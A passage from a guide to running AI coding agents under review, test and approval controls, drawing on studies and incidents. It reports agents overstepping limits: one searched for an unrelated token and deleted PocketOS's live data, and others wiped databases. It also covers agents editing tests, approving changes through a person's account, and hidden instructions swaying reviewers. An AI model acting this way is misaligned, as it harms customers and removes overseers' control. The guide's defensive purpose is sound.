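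Someone must also be able to remove a block, and it should not be the builder. The newsletter Main Branch notes that until recently, anyone with write access on GitHub could dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. That would have included a builder with an ordinary write credential. GitHub's repository rules can now limit who may dismiss a review to named people, teams or apps. The theatre names two people and neither agent, and it counts the blocks they overrule. If they overrule most of them, the reviewer's instructions or model is probably at fault.

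### What reviewing the rework is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on a second look at reworked code. Suppose 5% of 1,000 changes, or 50, are defective. Review catches 70% of them, leaving 15, and tests catch half of those, so 7.5 defects reach users.

Review also leads to rework, some of it on changes that had no defect. Suppose 200 changes need rework and the rework introduces a defect in 5% of them, adding 10 new defects. If the builder does the rework and the reviewer reads it, three of the 10 get past review, and 1.5 of those also get past the tests. If the reviewer makes the edits and nobody reviews them, only the tests can catch the defects, and five escape.

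| Escaped defects | Review catches 70% | Review catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| From the original changes | 7.5 | 20 |
| From rework that someone reviews | 1.5 | 4 |
| From rework that nobody reviews | 5 | 5 |
| Total with reviewed rework | 9 | 24 |
| Total with unreviewed rework | 12.5 | 25 |

With the better reviewer, the ban on editing reduces escaped defects from 12.5 to 9, or by 28%. With the worse one, it reduces them from 25 to 24. In this example, the reduction is always five times the reviewer's catch rate, so the ban helps less when the reviewer catches fewer defects.

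The relevant catch rate is the one on code the reviewer is actually given, because a reviewer that shares the builder's blind spots may do well on a benchmark but miss many of this builder's mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the builder and reviewer introduce defects at the same rate when they rework code. It counts only defects, so it can miss an edit that changes what the product does but passes every test.

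### How much AI reviewers miss

In current measurements, AI reviewers fall between the two columns of that table or below them. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but after stronger tests and a recheck of every label, 55 were labelled wrong and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers.

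| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low, medium and high effort | Correct patches rejected, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches. These were deliberately hard cases that ordinary tests had missed, but they are also the cases for which a team most needs a reviewer. At low effort, Opus gave a verdict with no recorded reasoning 18 times and passed the patch every time, including six wrong ones. A team that uses a low setting to save money may therefore be accepting patches that were barely reviewed. For Opus, medium effort caught nearly as many wrong patches as high effort and cost about nine cents a review.

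The miss rates may be too harsh, since some of the misses could have been reasonable passes. A model compared the stronger tests with the original bug reports and judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only six of the 55 wrong patches, and didn't require it for 32. Every setting had its lowest miss rate where the report did state the requirement, which is a modest argument for detailed plans. Two of the three authors also work for Trust My Bot, which makes a harness that runs an AI reviewer before every push.

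In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 real pull requests that had each introduced a known defect and checked whether AI reviewers named it. The best systems found about a third of the defects and nearly half of the high-severity ones. They ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which newer models have overtaken. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, although the models that judged the reviews rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that picks a reviewer by how helpful its comments sound could easily pick a poor one. The team can learn more by testing the reviewer on a few dozen old changes with known defects.

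If the reviewer catches one third of defects, the illustrative totals become 20 escaped defects per 1,000 changes when rework is reviewed and 21.7 when it isn't. The ban on editing still helps, but it prevents fewer than two of these defects.

Although false alarms look rare in these experiments, they can outnumber correct blocks when most changes are sound. Of the 1,000 changes, 950 have no defect. If the reviewer performs like Opus at medium effort, it wrongly blocks about 54 of these and rightly blocks about 26 of the 50 defective ones, so about two in three blocks are mistakes. The estimate is rough because the false-alarm rate comes from two patches out of 35, and the true rate could easily be 2% or 15%. At any of these rates, the builder will receive many unfounded blocks, so it needs the right to contest them.

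Human reviewers are not clearly a better standard. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to potential defects. That figure describes what reviewers write about and gives little indication of how many defects they miss, so it can't be compared with the rates above.

### Errors that models share

Review by a second agent is most useful when the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the builder's. Models from the same family share much of their training, and *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that a builder and reviewer from one family can therefore be expected to miss the same things.

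After their main experiment, Shen and colleagues had all three Claude models review three more patches at every effort setting. All 27 reviews passed the patch, although two of the three patches were wrong. The same models had accepted 59% of wrong patches in the main experiment, so nine passes in a row on even one wrong patch would have been very unlikely if the reviews had been independent. But the two wrong patches may have been hard for any model, and no model from another family reviewed them.

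Song compared reviewers more directly, using material written by Claude Opus 4.6, which also served as one of the reviewers. When the same model reviewed the material twice, starting fresh each time, both reviews caught 52% of the errors that either caught. For two different models, the figure was 37% to 46%. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing model families. Song also discarded one set of records because he couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output.

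Models from different developers also share errors. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors.

Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem than shared blind spots. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own code to that of DeepSeek, another developer's model, but mostly because its own code had more documentation. The preference was no longer significant once all the code was in a uniform style. Self-review varies a lot by model. The models in *Articulate but Wrong* caught about 68% of their own unintended changes in behaviour overall, but results ranged from one model that endorsed all of its changes to another that caught all of them.

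Giving the reviewer different evidence may matter more than giving it a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,880 scenarios, in which several models voted on whether to approve risky proposals. Models that all read the same evidence approved 62.9% of the proposals, while models with independent sources approved 22.9%. At the theatre, a reviewer that runs a cancellation and checks the seat map gets evidence that isn't in the builder's account of the change. If the budget allows, the theatre should also use a reviewer model from a different developer, but the model's ability to find known defects should matter more than its family.

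### Whether an agent's approval should count

A reviewer can have the power to block changes without the power to approve them. A wrong block loses the theatre some time, but a wrong approval moves a defect closer to users and may lead other people to check less carefully. A reviewer that misses half of the defects is still useful for blocking the rest, but if it could also approve changes, it would approve the defects it missed. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one patch in six is wrong before review, about one in 11 of those that Opus accepts at medium effort is still wrong. One in six is roughly the error rate for agents' Django patches that pass the ordinary tests.

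In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for letting agents approve changes. He claims that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team. He also opposes the usual compromise, in which agents write the code and people must review it. He argues that people cannot see the subtle errors in a long, plausible change, so they approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more code, people's capacity to review it stays the same, so the queue grows until review becomes a formality. He would have an independent agent sign off routine changes, such as bug fixes and dependency updates, while people would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal responsibility.

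Monperrus supports his criticism of human review better than his claim that agents review well. In Yan's study of permission policies, people in one group had approved most of the overreaching actions that agents carried out, which is the kind of rubber-stamping Monperrus describes. But he presents no new experiment on agent reviewers, and much of the evidence he cites shows that agents can write code that passes tests. Later studies that measured reviewing itself are less encouraging. Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers and should not gate merges, and Shen and colleagues found no setting that made a strong gate. Both studies show that agents miss a lot, but neither had people review the same changes, so they don't show whether people would miss less.

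Monperrus responds to the objection that a model may silently approve a defect by proposing that several independent agents should have to agree, perhaps using different models. The evidence on shared errors weakens that answer, particularly if all the agents read the same material. He concedes that hostile instructions hidden in a change could persuade a reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence. On accountability, he replies that ethical scrutiny never belonged in the review of each change, but in requirements and in monitoring after release. That may be true of ethics in general, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when the theatre issues a wrong refund.

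The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether a team can recognise routine changes in advance. A spelling correction on the theatre's help page is routine, but an update to the payment library can look like any other routine dependency update.

Since 1 September 2026, an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can count towards the approvals that a repository requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can switch it on for a whole organisation or for single repositories, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Enterprise administrators can only keep the feature off everywhere or let each organisation decide. If someone pushes new commits, the approval lapses. Every Copilot review also assesses whether the change is ready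 to approve, but this assessment doesn't count towards the required approvals. While the feature is off, Copilot's reviews are comments that neither approve a change nor formally request changes.

GitHub says that when the setting is on, Copilot's approval satisfies the rule just as a teammate's does. If the rule asks for one approval, Copilot's can therefore be the only one. GitHub has been stricter with people in a related case. The July 2025 version of its *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that, where approvals are required, a person who assigns an issue to Copilot's coding agent cannot approve the resulting pull request.

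The theatre does not let Copilot approve code changes, but it might let Copilot approve changes to its help pages, where mistakes are easy to see and reverse. It would keep refund code, tests, pipeline settings and the files containing Copilot's review instructions off the list of permitted paths. Copilot reads these instructions from the branch under review, so a builder could otherwise rewrite them and get an approval under the new version in the same pull request. An agent that approves through a person's account would bypass all of these settings, because GitHub would count the approval as that person's.

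## Setting up a test controller that cannot touch production

The test controller deploys to a running system, using commands and database addresses that can look almost the same for test and production. One wrong word in a command or address could therefore do more damage than a poor review, since the reviewer works on a copy of the code that the harness discards.

MewDesign's Test Release Controller does this job for a live commercial product. Pang and colleagues have published the controller's contract, with product-specific names and commands removed.

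### The controller's contract

Under the contract, the controller starts work only when the review of the newest revision has no open findings and no other run holds the lease on the test release. A lease is a claim on a task that expires after a set time. Without one, two runs could deploy different revisions to the same test environment, and nobody would know which revision the results came from. MewDesign's lease is a GitHub record that runs check by convention, so two runs that check it at the same moment may both find the environment free. A team can prevent this by having the deployment service refuse a second deployment while one is in progress.

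The controller must also gather context before it acts. On every run, it reloads the issue, the approved plan, the newest revision, the branch that revision will merge into, the required checks and the state of the test environment. It takes each of these from the system that holds the original, not from the builder's summary or its own memory of an earlier run. If someone resets the theatre's test database at lunchtime, the database state the controller loaded that morning is out of date.

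Its authority covers two actions. It may merge one approved revision to the test path, and it may start the test deployment.

The contract also bars the controller from deploying to production, writing production data, force-pushing, or treating an accepted deployment request as a finished deployment. A team can enforce the bans on production access by giving the controller no credentials that work in production. Limiting credentials doesn't prevent wrong conclusions, so the harness can block a pass until the required evidence is present. At MewDesign, some of the prohibitions have no enforcement beyond the written contract.

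The contract's verifier defines what counts as proof. The controller must confirm that the build matches the approved revision, identify the running version, check its health, read a limited portion of its logs, and run a smoke test, which is a short trial of the product's main functions as a user would use them.

The controller stops if the pull request has a new revision, the target branch has changed, an approval is old or ambiguous, a check is missing, another run holds a lease, or the running version doesn't match the build. Missing information never gives the controller more authority, even in cases not listed here. For example, if it can't determine whether an approval is still valid, it stops.

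Finally, the controller keeps a record of each run. After a successful release, it marks the approval as used and records the exact revision it merged and the evidence for each claim. If it stops, it records why. It files both records under the pull request and revision so that a later run can find them. If a run crashes halfway or the scheduler starts the same job twice, the new run can look for an existing deployment before it starts another. Pang and colleagues did not interrupt any runs on purpose, so they have shown that the recovery mechanism exists but not how well it works.

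### Why an accepted request is not a deployment

A hosting service usually answers a deployment request immediately and does the work afterwards. The answer, often HTTP 200, the web's standard success code, means only that the service has accepted the request. The build may still fail, or the new program may crash when it starts. When that happens, many services leave the old version running, which is good for users but misleading for a test controller. MewDesign added its rule after a deployment service accepted a request before the running system had changed.

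Suppose the theatre's builder fixes the bug that kept cancelled seats off sale, but the deployment fails and the test environment keeps running yesterday's version. The home page still loads, customers can log in, and the health check passes, so a test controller that checked only these things would pass a revision that had never run.

| Evidence | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
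| The service accepts the deployment request | The request arrived | The build may fail or never start |
| The build succeeds | The revision can become a working program | The old version may still be running |
| The running program's identifier matches the build | The right version is running | It may be crashing or rejecting requests |
| The health check passes and the program has not restarted | The program is up and answering | The new feature may not work |
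| A cancelled test seat goes back on sale | The feature works in this case | It may fail in other cases |

The identifier in the third row is usually a digest, a short code calculated from the program's contents. In practice, different contents give different digests, so a match is strong evidence that the service is running the intended build. A version number typed into a settings file is weaker evidence because it can change while the program stays the same.

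The best documented of MewDesign's three test releases met all of these conditions. The controller found the intended version running with no restarts, got a successful response from its public address, found no blocking errors in the part of the log it read, and ran two end-to-end checks that passed. This evidence came from the running system rather than from the service that had accepted the request. Pang and colleagues call this source-independent verification. It does not require another person or model to interpret the evidence, so a controller that misreads a log can still reach the wrong verdict. If logs or health data arrive late or not at all, the controller should report that it has no verdict yet.

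### Making "no production access" true

The systems around a test controller must block any attempt to reach production, because a contract that forbids access cannot prevent it. The controller must be separated from production in several places, since a single shared account or leftover password can give it access despite the other barriers.

Separate hosting accounts give the clearest boundary. A token issued for the test account gives no access to anything in the production account, even if the controller copies the wrong name into a command. Keeping both environments in one account is cheaper, but the boundary then depends on someone limiting every token correctly and on exactly what the hosting company's settings restrict. Railway, a hosting company, lets administrators mark an environment as restricted. Other team members then can't see its logs or settings, but they can still start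 a deployment by pushing code, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A team that relied on this setting to keep an agent from deploying to production would also need to protect the branch that production deploys from.

Sharing infrastructure with production can put it at serious risk. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how Alexey Grigorev, a developer, put a new website on the same infrastructure as an existing one because he thought two separate setups weren't worth the trouble. His coding agent, Claude Code, had advised against it. When he later asked the agent to remove duplicate resources, it used a file describing the whole shared setup and issued a command to destroy everything in that setup. The command took down both sites and deleted a database with two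 and a half years of records, along with the snapshots he had counted on as backups. Amazon, which hosted the sites, helped restore the data within about a day.

The test controller's machine should hold only the credentials the controller needs to merge to the test branch, start a test deployment, read the test environment's logs, and log in as a few invented customers. A developer's laptop is a poor place to run the controller because its configuration files may contain years of tokens. The test environment's settings also need care, because the builder's code runs there and can use any password it finds.

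Network rules give some protection if a password leaks. The theatre can set its production database to accept connections only from the production servers, so a connection from the test environment fails even with the right password. But hosting companies often manage test and production through one public address. A controller that must reach this address to deploy to test can also send it commands about production, so only the account and the token keep the two environments separate.

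The test database should run on its own server, with its own administrator login. If test and production share a server, an administrator's login may work on both databases. The controller needs to wipe the test database to start each test from a known state, and a separate server lets it do this as often as needed.

Backups should be kept in an account that no agent can use, and no credential that can delete the live data should also be able to delete the backups. Backups also need to be restored periodically as a test, because an untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable. Grigorev introduced a periodic restore test after his loss.

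The test environment should use invented data. If the theatre copies its live bookings there, every agent with test access can read customers' names and addresses, and a test of the cancellation feature may email those customers to say that their bookings are cancelled. The test environment also needs a test account with the payment company, or its test refunds will pay out real money.

Invented data can miss faults that appear only with the odd records that build up over years of use. A change to the bookings table might work on 200 tidy test bookings and fail on a booking from 2019 that has no email address. One answer is to test the change on a copy of the live data that the agents cannot read. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) announces such a service from Prisma, which makes database tools. The service will copy the production database, apply the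 change to the copy in isolation, and report whether the change worked. Its results must not contain customer records, or the agent will see some of them anyway.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which coding agents could use the repositories, test data and staging systems, but the architecture and file permissions kept the agents from reaching production data.

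### How an agent working in staging deleted PocketOS's live data

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Most of the published detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back.

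The agent was Cursor, a general coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was not a test controller, so the case is weak evidence of how an agent under a contract like MewDesign's would behave. But its task was in the staging environment, where a test controller also works.

According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a customer's data. It had no token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know it also carried authority over everything in the account.

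The agent sent one command with that token, and Railway's server deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and its backups disappeared with it. Crane says it took nine seconds.

On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On Sunday evening, Railway's chief executive restored the data within an hour from internal disaster backups, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in *Αδιανόητο* (2026). Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that the company keeps these copies offsite for every customer. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard.

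Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on volume deletions to the API, the interface that programs use. Previously, customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the dashboard, but one made through the API took effect immediately. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. These delays help only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes, but a company might take longer to miss an archive that it opens once a month.

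Railway confirms the most important parts of Crane's story: the agent found a token on the user's machine, the token covered the whole account, and the server carried out the deletion at once. The details about the staging task, the mismatched credentials and the token's original purpose come only from Crane. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit tokens. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project and environment, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. In either case, the token in the file could delete the live volume.

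The agent's "confession" is much weaker evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it was given. The model wrote this afterwards with access to the session's record, so it could have produced a fluent explanation whether or not that explanation described what led to the command. Being asked about an obvious disaster also invites an admission of fault. The Verge, in *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, also advises caution about details that the chatbot reported itself. The reply does suggest that the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands, and Crane says its wording fits both Cursor's published rules and his own.

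Fortunately, a team doesn't need to know the cause to see where separation would have helped.

| Step in the PocketOS case | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to fix the credential mismatch itself | A stop condition that ends the run on a credential error and calls a person |
| It searches unrelated files and finds a token | A separate machine that holds only the credentials for the task |
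| The token works on the live volume | Separate accounts for test and production, or a token limited to the test environment |
| The server deletes the volume at once | A delay during which a person can undo the deletion |
| The backups disappear with the volume | Backups in another account, which the token cannot reach |

The stop condition is the weakest of these measures if it exists only in the agent's instructions, because PocketOS's agent also had instructions and still deleted the live data. The other measures work regardless of what the agent decides. Either a separate machine or a narrower token would have saved the live data, and separate backups would have reduced the disruption from a weekend to a few hours at most. Network rules might not have helped, because the agent sent its command to Railway's general management address.

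### Replit in 2025 and the shadow database in 2026

Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that, before the PocketOS incident, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted another company's live database. This happened in July 2025 during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. People can follow such a rule because they remember the announcement, but the team should also withdraw an agent's credentials until the freeze ends.

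A deletion on 28 July 2026 was even closer to a test controller's work, because an agent gave a tool the production database to use as a test database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) summarises the developer's own Reddit post about it. He had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure unsupervised. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of that structure. The command needs a shadow database, a disposable one for replaying earlier changes, and the agent gave it the live database's address.

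Prisma's tool empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. In this case, it reset all 22 tables. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the tool then began to rebuild the structure from an outdated set of files, so two tables missing from those files disappeared completely. The agent noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer, who later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

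People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway user describes running the same command with the production address and losing every table. Prisma's *Shadow database* warns users not to give both databases the same address, but the tool had no way to distinguish a disposable database from a live one.

Madden argues that tools are more to blame for such losses than agents. He points out that when a warning blocks an automated run, the error message often includes the option that skips the warning, and an agent trying to finish its task may use it. His remedy is a new version of Prisma with no reset command and no shadow database. He has a product to promote, but he concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production credentials from opening its own connection. Better tool design can make mistakes less likely, but the test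 controller still has to be separated from production to guard against those that remain.

A delay on deleting volumes, like Railway's, would not have helped in the shadow database case, because the tool emptied the tables without deleting the volume. At the theatre, the test controller's machine would hold only the test database's address. If the controller passed that address to the wrong option, the only loss would be some made-up bookings.

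### Why the controller reports faults but does not repair them

A test controller that finds a fault may misdiagnose it, yet it often has the tools to act on that diagnosis. It could restart the program, correct a setting or clear a stuck job, and the release would continue without waiting for anyone.

Ferris and Bonilla report a case of this on the healthcare platform. A monitor classified legitimate, long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automatic repair, which disrupted the platform. If the monitor had been limited to raising alarms, someone would have investigated a false alarm and gone back to work. The study gives too few details to show how serious the disruption was.

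The platform handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. Its operator, who has no formal training in software engineering, built it using coding agents. One agent wrote the code, separate agents reviewed it in fresh sessions, and she inspected each change in staging before approving it for production. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records, including decision logs, audit reports and incident records.

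Several checks had given false reassurance. Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so it left out checks that never ran.

That last fault is easy to reproduce in a test controller. Suppose the theatre has 20 release checks and five crash before reporting. If the other 15 pass, the controller can truthfully report that every result it received was a pass, although it has confirmed only 75% of the required checks. To prevent this, the harness keeps the list of expected checks and counts any check with a missing or empty result for the current revision as a failure.

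The evidence from this study is useful but narrow. It covers one platform and one operator, who helped create the process under study, and nobody compared that process with another way of working. Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise. They compared its checks with four published security references that the operator had not consulted when she built them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That figure measures how many topics the checks addressed, not how well they worked. The incidents are more persuasive, because a single case is enough to show that a monitor with repair powers can cause a disruption by acting on its own misreading.

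Letting the controller make repairs also makes its test results unreliable. If the theatre's controller finds that cancellations fail and edits a setting on the test server until they work, the test environment no longer runs what the reviewer approved. The team may then release the approved revision without the edit, and the fault will appear in production. The controller would also be judging its own repair, and the theatre doesn't let its reviewer edit code for the same reason.

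Test environments can fail for mundane reasons, such as a full disk or a database that an earlier test left in a bad state. Sending every fault to a person would be slow, and some repairs are harmless, so the theatre lets the controller run one prepared script that resets the test environment to a known state and redeploys the same revision. The controller may do this once per revision, and its report must include the original failure even if the repeat passes, because an intermittent fault may be real. For example, two cancellations that arrive at the same moment might fail only one time in ten.

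The test controller hands everything else back to whoever has authority over it. Faults in the code go to the builder, and faults in the settings or the hosting account go to a person. Under this rule, an agent that found mismatched credentials in staging would report them and stop.

### Who may edit the tests

A test controller that can't repair the system could still make its report show a pass by editing the test that failed, and the reader would have no sign that anything had gone wrong. The theatre's authority table therefore bars the test controller from editing tests.

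The builder does have that permission, and it could weaken a test without intending to cheat. Suppose an existing test checks that the theatre keeps the booking fee when a customer cancels. The builder's new code refunds the fee, so the test fails. The builder concludes that the test is out of date and changes the expected refund from £40 to £42. All the tests now pass, and the theatre loses £2 on every cancellation.

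Ferris and Bonilla note that coding agents may modify their own tests, but they do not count how often this happened on the healthcare platform. One bad edit to pipeline settings can hide many later faults, which is a reason to keep those settings under human control. The same is true of tests, so there is a similar case for limiting the builder's control over them.

Tests can be poor even when nobody has tampered with them. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Huang and colleagues, who found that when a model's prompt contains incorrect code, the tests it writes can be much less accurate and worse at finding bugs. A builder that writes its tests after its code runs the same risk. The wrong Django patches in the experiment by Shen and colleagues had all passed their ordinary tests.

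The theatre deals with this by keeping two sets of tests. The ordinary tests sit beside the source code, where the builder can add to or change them. The release checks are a smaller set that the controller runs in the test environment. People maintain these checks as part of the pipeline settings, and no agent can edit them. One release check books seat C14, cancels it, and confirms that the seat is back on sale and that the refund equals the ticket price without the booking fee. The builder's edit to the ordinary test would not affect this check, so the controller would still catch the wrong refund.

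Writing release checks takes people's time, so the theatre has them only for bookings, refunds and logins. An agent can draft a new check from the approved plan, preferably before the builder starts, so the draft can't copy a mistake from the builder's code. A person compares the draft with the plan before adding it.

The harness can also help the reviewer judge changes to the ordinary tests. It runs the old tests on the new code and lists every test that the builder has deleted, switched off or altered. If an old test fails, the builder must point to the line of the plan that changed the requirement, and the reviewer decides whether that line did change it. In the booking fee example, the builder would have no such line to cite. The harness then runs the new tests on the old code. A test for a bug fix should fail there because the bug is still present, so a test that passes isn't testing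 the fix.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the healthcare platform's operator told Ferris and Bonilla. She had specific failures recreated to confirm that the tests meant to catch them did so. At the theatre, this would mean making a disposable copy of the code, removing the line that puts a cancelled seat back on sale, and rerunning the seat test. If the test fails, it catches the original bug, though it might still miss a slightly different one. If it still passes, it would have missed the original bug too.

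Sometimes a release check will be wrong, perhaps because the manager has changed the booking fee and nobody has updated the expected refund. The controller still reports a failure, and the change waits until a person corrects the check.

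## Deciding who can approve, merge and release

After the test controller passes the theatre's cancellation feature, the feature stays in the test environment. Someone still has to approve it for customers, merge it into the main version and deploy it. Under the theatre's authority table, only people can merge or deploy. To enforce this, the pipeline must be able to check what an approval covers and distinguish a person's approval from an agent's.

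### What an approval has to record

If the manager writes "looks good, go ahead" under a pull request, she could mean the plan, the code or the release, and the builder might push more code a minute later. MewDesign avoids this by treating an approval as a receipt that the pipeline can use once. Pang and colleagues define the receipt, r, as seven fields:

r = ⟨actor, action, target, version, scope, issuedAt, consumed⟩

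| Field | What it holds | Example at the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| actor | The account that gave the approval | A developer's account |
| action | What the approval allows | Release |
| target | The work item and the environment | The cancellation pull request, production |
| version | One exact revision | The commit identifier of the head |
| scope | The limits of the action | One merge to main and one deployment |
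| issuedAt | When the person approved | 2 October, 14:10 |
| consumed | Whether the pipeline has already used it | No |

Before any step with serious consequences, the harness compares the receipt with G, the current state of the project. H(G) is the newest revision in that state. The receipt is valid under this condition:

valid(r, G) ⇔ trusted(r.actor) ∧ r.target = target(G) ∧ r.version = H(G) ∧ allowed(r.action, r.scope) ∧ ¬r.consumed ∧ fresh(r, G)

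The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". An approval is valid only if it comes from an account on the list of approvers and names this work item, this environment and the newest revision. The action must also fall within the approval's scope, and the approval must not have been used before by the pipeline, expired, or lapsed for some other stated reason. If any condition fails, the step stops.

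If the builder changes anything after the approval, even to correct a spelling mistake, the approval is void. Otherwise the harness or an agent would have to decide which edits are too small to matter, and adding a single zero can turn a £40 refund into a £400 one.

MewDesign is equally strict about wording. In one case, a person replied to a plan with the approval phrase and extra text. The pipeline didn't accept the reply, and work began only when the exact phrase arrived about two hours later. The delay is a drawback, but the rule stops a program from reading "approved, once the fee is fixed" as an approval.

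### Why approval for test does not cover production

A receipt that names the test environment fails the check for a production release, even if everything else on it is valid. Pang and colleagues make this a general property of the pipeline, so authority over a lower-stakes environment never implies authority over a higher-stakes one.

One reason is that the approver accepts a different risk each time. A developer who is allowed to risk an afternoon's testing might need the manager's agreement before risking customers' refunds.

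A person who approves a revision for testing can't yet consider the test results, which are the main reason to release it. Even a sound change can also be wrong to release on a particular day, such as when there is a sold-out show that evening.

### How a new revision voided an approval at MewDesign

The most detailed case in MewDesign's records begins with a plan published at 05:17 UTC, which a person approved at 08:03. The reviewer recorded its findings at 11:40, and the test controller locked one revision for testing at 12:42. A person approved that revision at 13:52. At 14:16, the controller recorded that the right version was running and had passed its checks.

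At 14:59, the change was revised after review. The lock, approval and test evidence applied only to the old revision, so they were void, and two minutes later the pipeline had a replacement path to the test environment. When the reviewer inspected the replacement at 15:56, the required CI checks were green, but they were for an earlier state of the target branch, so the reviewer stopped the change instead of reusing them.

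CI systems often test a trial merge, which combines a change with its target branch. If the target branch changes after the test, the earlier pass applies to a combination that will not be released. At the theatre, the cancellation code might pass its tests on Monday and fail them on Tuesday because another change has renamed a database column it reads.

This single episode shows that the check worked when a real revision arrived at an awkward moment. Pang and colleagues did not deliberately submit stale approvals to test the check, so they give no failure rate. They also acknowledge that a new commit can arrive between the harness's approval check and the merge.

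The formula's first condition checks an account rather than a person, a weakness that comparing revisions can't fix. MewDesign's agents share a person's GitHub account, so if that person is also an approver, an agent could post the exact phrase and satisfy every condition.

### Twelve weeks of merges at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how far this problem can spread. He is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose product reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. It planned to show that someone other than the author had approved every change.

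The engineering team had three people. The lead ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and two engineers reviewed pull requests and wrote code, also with agents. No agent had its own GitHub account. One of the lead's sessions merged changes through his account, and another reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals through the same account.

The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He inferred that the other 428 involved agents because they came from the lead's account, where agents did nearly all the work. He could check 342 of the inferred cases against saved transcripts, and an agent had opened 330 of them.

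He then recomputed from GitHub's records whether, before each merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision merged and the required test had started, finished and passed on that revision. He left out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates third-party libraries.

To find out who had acted, he searched about 2,240 saved session files for approvals and merges and matched them to GitHub events. A hand check of 30 matches confirmed 29. The transcripts go back only to 14 September, but they cover the whole time the team worked under the approval rule.

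| Period in 2026 | How the rules worked | Merges | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | Administrators could merge without approval | 391 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | The rules applied, with suspensions for individual merges | 59 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | The rules stayed on for main and production | 273 | 267 (98%) |
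| Enforced, merges into main only | The rules stayed on | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, 379 of the 391 merges had passed the tests, but 264 had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had an approval for an earlier revision.

### Whose approvals they were

In 71 of those 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that an agent submitted it every time. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers from the engineer's side. In those 57, an agent had helped to build the change and an agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person checking another's work. An auditor who saw only the last row of that table would miss this and conclude that the control worked perfectly.

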